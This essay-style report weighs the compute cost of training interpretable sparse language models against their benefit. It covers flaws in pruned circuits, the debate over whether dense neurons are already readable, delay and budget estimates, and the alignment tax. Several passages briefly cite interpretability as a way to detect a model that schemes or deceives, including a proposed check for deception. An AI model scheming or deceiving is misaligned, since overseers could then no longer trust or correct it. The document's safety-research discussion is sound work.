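The clearest failure came from the task with two people. Drori pruned the model using only sentences in which they had opposite genders, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". A circuit can predict "him" by matching Leo's gender or by choosing the opposite of Mia's, but only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% on same-gender prompts, so it can't have relied on the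 second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different starting points. Of the 77 runs that reached the target loss, many produced circuits that gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts.

### Why pruning goes wrong, and what that means for sparse models

Pruning favors any set of nodes that gives the right answers. With thousands of nodes to choose from, it can remove some that matter as long as their effects cancel out. Removing most nodes also shrinks the values in the residual stream. The LayerNorm just before the model's prediction scales up what is left, so a few weak contributions can determine the answer. When Drori fixed the LayerNorm's scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. On same-gender prompts, they also worked better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one.

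Gao and colleagues checked their circuits by removing them from the full model, which made performance collapse. This shows that the nodes are necessary for that performance, but a node could pass this check and still play a different role in the full model than in the pruned circuit. Their prediction that the full model would close long nested lists incorrectly is better evidence, because it tested an explanation on the full model.

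Drori's circuits may also be less faithful than those of Gao and colleagues, who set the removed nodes to their average values. Drori set them to zero because this usually produced smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, the pronoun circuit would have needed about 100 nodes instead of 10.

That tenfold difference is a good reason to distrust circuit size as a measure of interpretability. Circuit size depends on what replaces the removed nodes, whether the LayerNorm is free to adjust, and whether one counts nodes, as Drori did, or edges. A procedure that finds smaller circuits can give worse explanations. Even a faithful circuit covers only one task, so 20 small circuits may leave most of a model unexplained.

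Drori criticizes only the pruning method and says the results are little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. The per-weight study supports this distinction, since it found an advantage for sparse models without pruning them. But the factor of 16 is now hard to interpret, because Gao and colleagues pruned both kinds of model in the same way and nobody knows how much the shortcuts shrank each model's circuits. Drori proposes finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to satisfy it, and checking whether the sparse circuits are still smaller. One option is to switch off random or deliberately difficult subsets of the nodes outside a circuit, so that the circuit can't depend on one convenient combination being absent.

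### The claim that dense neurons are already readable

The benefit of sparsity also depends on how well researchers can read an ordinary model. Arora and colleagues reported that MLP neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features can. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, went much further, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons, including some he had helped make famous.

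One neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed shape they share. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a snail's shell. Cammarata then trained versions of InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% in the improved model.

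For language models, his main figure comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a dense model from Alibaba. The audit treats a neuron's positive and negative activations, which he calls its poles, as separate units. It estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

Cammarata reads a neuron by looking for one idea that connects the texts that activate it, including what comes next in them. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated functions until he noticed that it often predicts the word "boat". His tool didn't show this because it analyzed only the preceding text. He also expects neurons to acquire related meanings as they develop, which he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

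The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. At weaker activations, the *Titanic* neuron also responds to other voyages and to steam engines. These could count as one job or several, and Cammarata accepts that the figure changes with such choices. He treats it as a rough guide and doubts that a single score matters much.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), on his Substack, thezvi, points out that the 90% is not directly comparable with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret in 2023. The older figure is for GPT-2 XL, a much earlier model. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata has since looked at a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL and thinks that about 70% have one main meaning. Since the model is the same, the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools and a different standard, though how much comes from each is unclear.

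### The objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture, and several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic to him. Any audit that searches for a unifying idea has a serious problem, because a determined reader can find something in common between almost any two concepts. The label "pointed shape" is a discovery only if it predicts which new images will activate the neuron.

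Nanda is also concerned that researchers may understand much of what a neuron does and still be unable to guarantee that they haven't missed something. Even an accurate label for each neuron would not reveal what combinations of neurons do. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks.

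Others object to the scale of the claim. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. According to the same summary, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside leading models. Hilton's figure doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's 90%, since someone could label most neurons and still understand very little of how they work together.

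### Later tests

In Goodfire's more technical companion paper from November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on individual neurons and write descriptions of them. A second model used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. The second model could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

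These tests partly answer the objection about loose labels, because a description has to predict something. But random text is an easy contrast, and the simulation covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons are truly polysemantic. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, so their results are weak evidence about dense models, whose neurons may be harder to read than those in experts.

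Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, provide better evidence on dense models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in the dense model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to unrelated questions about a password cracker and the author of a Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, though a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

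In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers tested whether neurons are useful in practice. They report that neurons, which needed no extra training, usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose, but can steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

Other tests measure how many neurons matter on each token. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert activations, the loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models, 17 of them dense. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token, and the largest, with 27 billion, needed 21.5%. But the largest model has many more neurons, so it needed about 286,000 per token, compared with about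 14,000 for the smallest.

Part of the experts' apparent clarity may also come from how the router groups tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends less on which token is being routed. It has also left Cammarata's 90% claim for a later study.

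All of these tests depend on the text researchers choose. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes this point, noting that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that works on ordinary web text could fail in those situations. The per-weight study has the same weakness, since it tests its descriptions on new text from the same source as the text used to write them.

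### What would sparsity still add?

If Cammarata is right, designs that mainly make neurons easier to label would be much less appealing. Korznikov and colleagues' activation-sparse model, for example, scored 0.866, against 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss. But both models are tiny, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions. Cammarata expects larger models to have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise, and research agents may describe them better than GPT-4o-mini could. Either change could raise the dense model's score more than the sparse model's, which is already close to 1.

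Activation sparsity would still reduce how many neurons someone has to consider at once. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo needs about 45,000 neurons per token to stay within the 2.9% limit, or about 2,800 in each of its 16 layers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model that Cetin and colleagues trained to be sparse uses about 29 per layer, with a loss 2.5% above that of the ordinary version. OLMo therefore needs roughly a hundred times as many neurons per layer for a similar rise in loss, though it might need fewer if further training let it adapt.

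Weight sparsity has the most to offer even if dense neurons are readable, because labeling a neuron doesn't explain how it gets its value. In a dense model, every neuron takes input from every channel, and each channel can combine the outputs of many earlier neurons. Researchers can estimate which of these inputs matter on a given text, as Tigges and colleagues do, but others may matter on other texts. In a weight-sparse model, a zero weight rules out a direct connection on every text, so a complete list of a neuron's inputs can be short enough to check. Such a list would help with Nanda's concern about completeness, but so far only about 10 to 15% of the nonzero weights on these lists have an explanation that passes the robust test.

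A fair test of the benefit would be to give the same research agents a sparse and a dense model with equal loss and ask them to predict how each behaves on unfamiliar text. Existing studies use different models, tools and standards, so subtracting one study's percentage from another's wouldn't show how much interpretability sparsity adds.

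## How should the cost be weighed against the benefit?

Whether a compute multiplier is acceptable depends on what the model is for. If a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, needed 100 times the compute to train, its developer would fall years behind its rivals. The same multiplier might add a few thousand dollars to the cost of a small model that researchers only want to study. The cost of checking a large model for one dangerous behaviour could fall anywhere between these, depending on how much of the model's ability the behaviour involves.

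### From a multiplier to a delay

Suppose a developer spends as much on training as its strongest rivals but uses a sparse design with a multiplier of 100. Its model is then as good as a dense one trained on a hundredth of the budget, which the rivals could have trained some time ago. If frontier training compute grows by a constant factor each year, the delay in years is

delay = ln(multiplier) / ln(annual growth factor)

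Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) that the annual growth factor has been 5 since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. Over that range, a multiplier of 100 means a delay of 2.6 to 3.3 years.

Growth in compute may slow. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their compute faster than the world has. Once they use most of the world's AI chips, their compute can grow only about as fast as chip production, and the computing power sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. Training runs have also become longer, but Epoch AI expects that extending them beyond about nine months will not be worthwhile, and frontier runs should reach that length around 2027. Slower growth lengthens every delay, as the last column shows.

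| Multiplier | Example | Delay at 5× growth | Delay at 2.5× growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | MoE with 32 experts | 0.7 years ahead | 1.3 years ahead |
| 1.5 | Sparse attention added to OLMo-7B | 3 months | 5 months |
| 3 | None | 0.7 years | 1.2 years |
| 5.7 | TinyStories model with 8 active neurons per layer, on dense kernels | 1.1 years | 1.9 years |
| 100 | Weight sparsity, low estimate | 2.9 years | 5.0 years |
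| 1,000 | Weight sparsity, high estimate | 4.3 years | 7.5 years |

All of this assumes that multipliers measured on small models hold at frontier scale, which nobody has tested for weight sparsity. The formula also leaves out better training methods. A developer could train its sparse model with methods developed since the dense models of three years ago were trained. If better methods contributed another factor of 3 a year, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year, and a multiplier of 100 would mean a delay of only 1.7 years.

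It is unclear whether sparse models would benefit fully from those methods. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the post-training techniques behind reasoning models cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. But these techniques require running the model many times during training, and a weight-sparse model needs extra compute on every run.

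### From a multiplier to a budget

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. It cost around $500 million, or $1 million per 10²⁴ FLOPs. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI historically increased training compute about 100-fold with each GPT generation. GPT-3 took 3.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, so we can use the cost per FLOP and the 100-fold increase to roughly estimate the price of a weight-sparse model at each GPT level.

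| Level of capability | Dense training compute (FLOPs) | Sparse model at 100× | Sparse model at 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | $3,000 | $30,000 |
| GPT-2 | 3 × 10²¹ | $300,000 | $3 million |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | $30 million | $300 million |
| GPT-4 | 3 × 10²⁵ | $3 billion | $30 billion |

At the low estimate, an interpretable GPT-3 would take about as much compute as GPT-4 did. An interpretable GPT-4 would take 3 × 10²⁷ FLOPs, six times as much as Grok 4. Josh You of Epoch AI told the news site Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOPs would need at least 200,000 GPUs, so an interpretable GPT-4 would need at least 600,000 to train in the same time. Epoch AI reports that chips' performance per dollar improves by 49% a year. If that continues, the prices should fall by about a third each year.

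The upper rows are more reliable than the lower ones because the published sparse models match dense models trained with at most about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and GPT-3 took about 160,000 times as much. If the multiplier grows only as dense compute to the power 0.1, it more than triples over that range, raising the cost from $30 million to about $100 million. If it shrinks at the same rate, the cost falls to about $9 million.

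Memory is another obstacle. A sparse GPT-3 would need about 48 billion nonzero weights even if each were as useful as 3.65 dense ones, the maximum under the scaling law of Frantar and colleagues. At a density of 1 in 1,000, the full matrices would have 48 trillion entries. Storing them at two bytes each would fill the memory of 1,200 H100s, before counting the optimiser's running averages.

Running the sparse model also costs more. A dense GPT-3 performs about 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations per token, which would cost 35 cents per million tokens at Grok 4's price per operation. The sparse version would cost $35 to $350 per million tokens on dense kernels, though good sparse kernels could reduce this considerably. Researchers who ran a billion tokens through the sparse version would pay $35,000 to $350,000, much less than the training cost. A service that handled a trillion tokens a day would pay at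 least $35 million daily, compared with $350,000 for the dense model.

### What a deployed frontier model can afford

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, an annual rate of about $40 billion. At the same capability and usage, a multiplier of 1.5 on the whole bill would add $20 billion a year. A multiplier of 100 would bring the bill to about $4 trillion a year, over four times the industry's annual capital spending on AI, which Epoch AI puts at just under $1 trillion.

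The multiplier applies to experiments as well as the final training run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. A developer working on sparse models would have to run its experiments on sparse models too, or run fewer experiments.

A company could instead accept a weaker model, but it would have little to sell. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures. Under the 5× annual trend, a multiplier above 5 would put a frontier developer's product more than a year behind, and customers could run an equally good open model on their own graphics cards for little more than the cost of electricity.

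### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is what a developer gives up, in money, time or capability, by making a system safe instead of building the most capable system it can. If interpretability makes a model safer, the extra compute needed to train an interpretable model instead of a dense one is part of that tax.

If only one developer spends the extra compute to train interpretable models, it loses customers to its rivals. Its revenue falls, so it can afford less compute and ends up further behind than the formula predicts. It also does little for overall safety, because most people go on using the rivals' models.

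The release of GPT-5 suggests that a leading company will accept little delay. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, partly because of competition. Anthropic's models had been doing better at coding, and applying the new post-training methods to a larger model would have taken too long. If that is right, OpenAI gave up a stronger model to avoid a delay that was probably much shorter than the 2.9 years a multiplier of 100 implies.

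If every developer had to accept the same increase in training cost, none would fall behind the others, but all their models would arrive later. That delay might be acceptable at a cost multiplier of 1.5 but would be much harder to agree on at 100. The multiplier also affects whether such an agreement would last, because a developer that secretly went back to dense training would gain three months at 1.5 and nearly three years at 100.

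### A smaller model built for study

Researchers who want to learn how language models work don't need to build competitive ones. Leo Gao, the first author of the weight-sparse paper, makes the case for small readable models in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from December 2025. He compares understanding a network's mechanism to using a debugger instead of printing values and guessing. Two explanations of a model's behaviour may predict the same outputs, for example when a model might be scheming, and researchers can tell them apart only by examining its internals. He also expects knowledge of mechanisms to carry over to future models better than safety methods that work for unknown reasons.

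His route starts with an interpretable GPT-1, from which researchers would learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2. By the estimate above, even the GPT-2 would cost no more than about $3 million, so the obstacle is the lack of a method, not money. Gao admits that neurons and connections picked at random from the sparse models are generally much less interpretable than those in the published circuits, and that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of interpretability.

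An interpretable GPT-3 is harder to justify. At the low estimate, it would take about 500 times as much compute as the suite of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2. Gao and colleagues hope that sparse and dense models of all sizes share circuit motifs, which are small recurring patterns of computation, so that the motifs in a readable model would show researchers what to look for in a frontier one. The evidence for this is thin: sparse and dense models do poorly on the same tokens, and the trick with long nested lists caused errors in both, but all of these models were small. A GPT-3-level model is also probably too weak to scheme in sophisticated ways, so studying it could reveal general mechanisms but not the ones people worry about most.

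A commenter on Gao's essay doubts that full understanding is possible, however much is spent, because models absorb more of the world's detail than one person can hold in mind. Even answering one question at a time would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that made the answer wrong. The commenter still wants this research to continue as part of a wider portfolio, partly because it is more likely to apply to very different future systems. That is a reasonable case for funding the cheap models now and the $30 million one only after they succeed.

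### A check on one dangerous behaviour

Gao and colleagues propose a narrow bridged model for behaviours such as deception. Its cost depends on how capable the sparse model must be to imitate the frontier model on the chosen texts.

If the sparse model only had to match GPT-2, training it with 100 to 1,000 times the compute of a dense model would take 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, or 0.06 to 0.6% of the compute used to train Grok 4. A developer could do that for every major release. If it had to match GPT-3, the share would rise to between 6 and 60%. These figures leave out the compute for running the frontier model alongside the sparse one. Deception is a difficult case because deceiving people well requires keeping track of what they know and what they are likely to check, and the sparse model would have to do this too.

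Gao's essay mentions that the cost might be reduced by making only part of a network sparse and using gradient routing, a technique that controls which parts each training example can change. If the dangerous behaviour could be confined to the sparse part, the rest could stay dense.

For this use, the benefit depends on how completely the method reveals the model's structure. The commenter's point about hidden structure applies here, with self-repair as a practical example: when researchers disable one component, others can take over its job. Finding a circuit for deception would be valuable because developers could study it and test whether removing it helps. A check that finds nothing would be much weaker evidence and should not by itself justify releasing a model.

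### Does sparsity guess at the wrong structure?

*Why not just train for interpretability* questions whether designs like these are worth their training cost at all. It argues that the world divides into parts in a way that researchers have to discover, and that a network trained on data about the world therefore does too. It compares choosing an architecture because it looks readable to redrawing a wrong map of New York without visiting the city.

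The post accepts that information about the world is generally sparse, but argues that this doesn't settle the details, such as whether to make weights or activations sparse, and with what kind of penalty. A wrong guess produces a mess that shows the guess was wrong but not how to fix it. With so many details to get right, trial and error would take too long. The post gives random forests, which combine many decision trees, as an example of a design that looked readable in theory but turned out about as hard to interpret as today's networks.

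A member of the weight-sparse team replied in the comments that rough guesses have already helped. Sparse autoencoders assume only that few features are active at once. They could have found meaningless patterns, but their features seem closer to real concepts than neurons do. When the team added the assumption that few features interact, circuits that had required a huge, tangled set of autoencoder features became simple. On this view, researchers can keep adding constraints and check each time whether the model becomes easier to understand. Another commenter had decided against trying weight sparsity because it didn't fit their picture of how networks compute, but thought the results might be better than they had predicted.

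The team's experiments support the reply on one point, which is that researchers can learn more from a failed guess than that it failed. For example, mild activation sparsity helped and strong activation sparsity hurt, so researchers know which way to adjust it. But this feedback is only as reliable as the measure used, circuit size, which can mislead. Sparse autoencoders are also a less impressive precedent if dense neurons turn out to be largely readable already.

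A third commenter described spending months making a DNA model interpretable by trial and error. The work produced many readable neurons, enough for a useful tool. The commenter had expected one neuron for each of two 22-letter DNA patterns, but the model had groups of neurons that each responded to a single position. A chart of how similar the activations were to each other helped most, revealing structure that the commenter doubts any obvious kind of sparsity would have made clearer. The case shows that trial and error can produce a useful tool while leaving much of the structure hidden.

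Gao's essay describes a way to combine the two views. Weight sparsity is so inefficient partly because it builds in few assumptions about how the connections should be arranged. Once researchers know which patterns recur in small models, they could add those patterns to the design and relax the general constraint. Gao and colleagues also hope to combine weight sparsity with expert routing, which might let each expert keep more nonzero weights without becoming polysemantic. Nobody has tested whether the multipliers for the two methods can be multiplied together, but if they can, 100 for weight sparsity and 0.3 for routing would give 30, a delay of 2.1 years instead of 2.9.

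### Could the right constraint save compute?

One reply to the LessWrong post goes further and argues that the cost could become negative. According to the reply, weak pressure towards readability has little effect and strong pressure severely damages the model's performance, but only because the constraint prevents the model from organising itself as the data require. A constraint that matched the true structure of the data would narrow the search helpfully, making the model both easier to read and cheaper to train. Developers would then adopt the design without any agreement or regulation.

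MoEs are the nearest existing example of an architecture that is both efficient and easier to read, with multipliers of about 0.14 to 0.5. But developers chose them for their efficiency, and their neurons seem only somewhat easier to read than a dense model's. The DNA model suggests that the two benefits don't always occur together. Building the relationship between DNA's two strands into the network made training much faster, but the constrained models never seemed to develop features that treat both strands alike, which many unconstrained models learned.

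The member of the weight-sparse team doubts that even fully understanding a GPT model would make training much more efficient, since the same effort spent on ordinary capabilities research would achieve far more. On this view, understanding how a model generalises is different from knowing how to train one efficiently.

The commenter who proposed a negative tax also warns that partial understanding could make models more powerful before it makes them safe. *The case for a negative alignment tax* supports looking for negative-tax techniques but cautions against advancing capabilities before robust ones exist, and against presenting capability gains as safety work.

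The balance of cost and benefit could also improve if the benefit grew with scale. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that among models trained to be interpretable, larger ones separate human concepts more cleanly than smaller ones. This goes against the common expectation that larger models are harder to interpret, but it needs independent confirmation because the company is reporting on its own models.

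### What a paper should report

Many of the multipliers here are estimates pieced together from losses, model sizes and scaling laws fitted to other data. Researchers who propose an interpretable design could make most of that guesswork unnecessary by reporting:

- the losses of well-tuned dense models trained on the same data at several compute budgets, so that readers can work out the multiplier and see whether it changes with scale;
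- all the compute used, including any dense model the design starts from, with zeros counted as the hardware processes them, and the measured training time;
- the compute and memory needed to run the finished model;
- interpretability scores for sparse and dense models with equal loss, using the best available method for each;
- the share of the whole model that the explanations cover, and how well they predict its behaviour on unfamiliar text.
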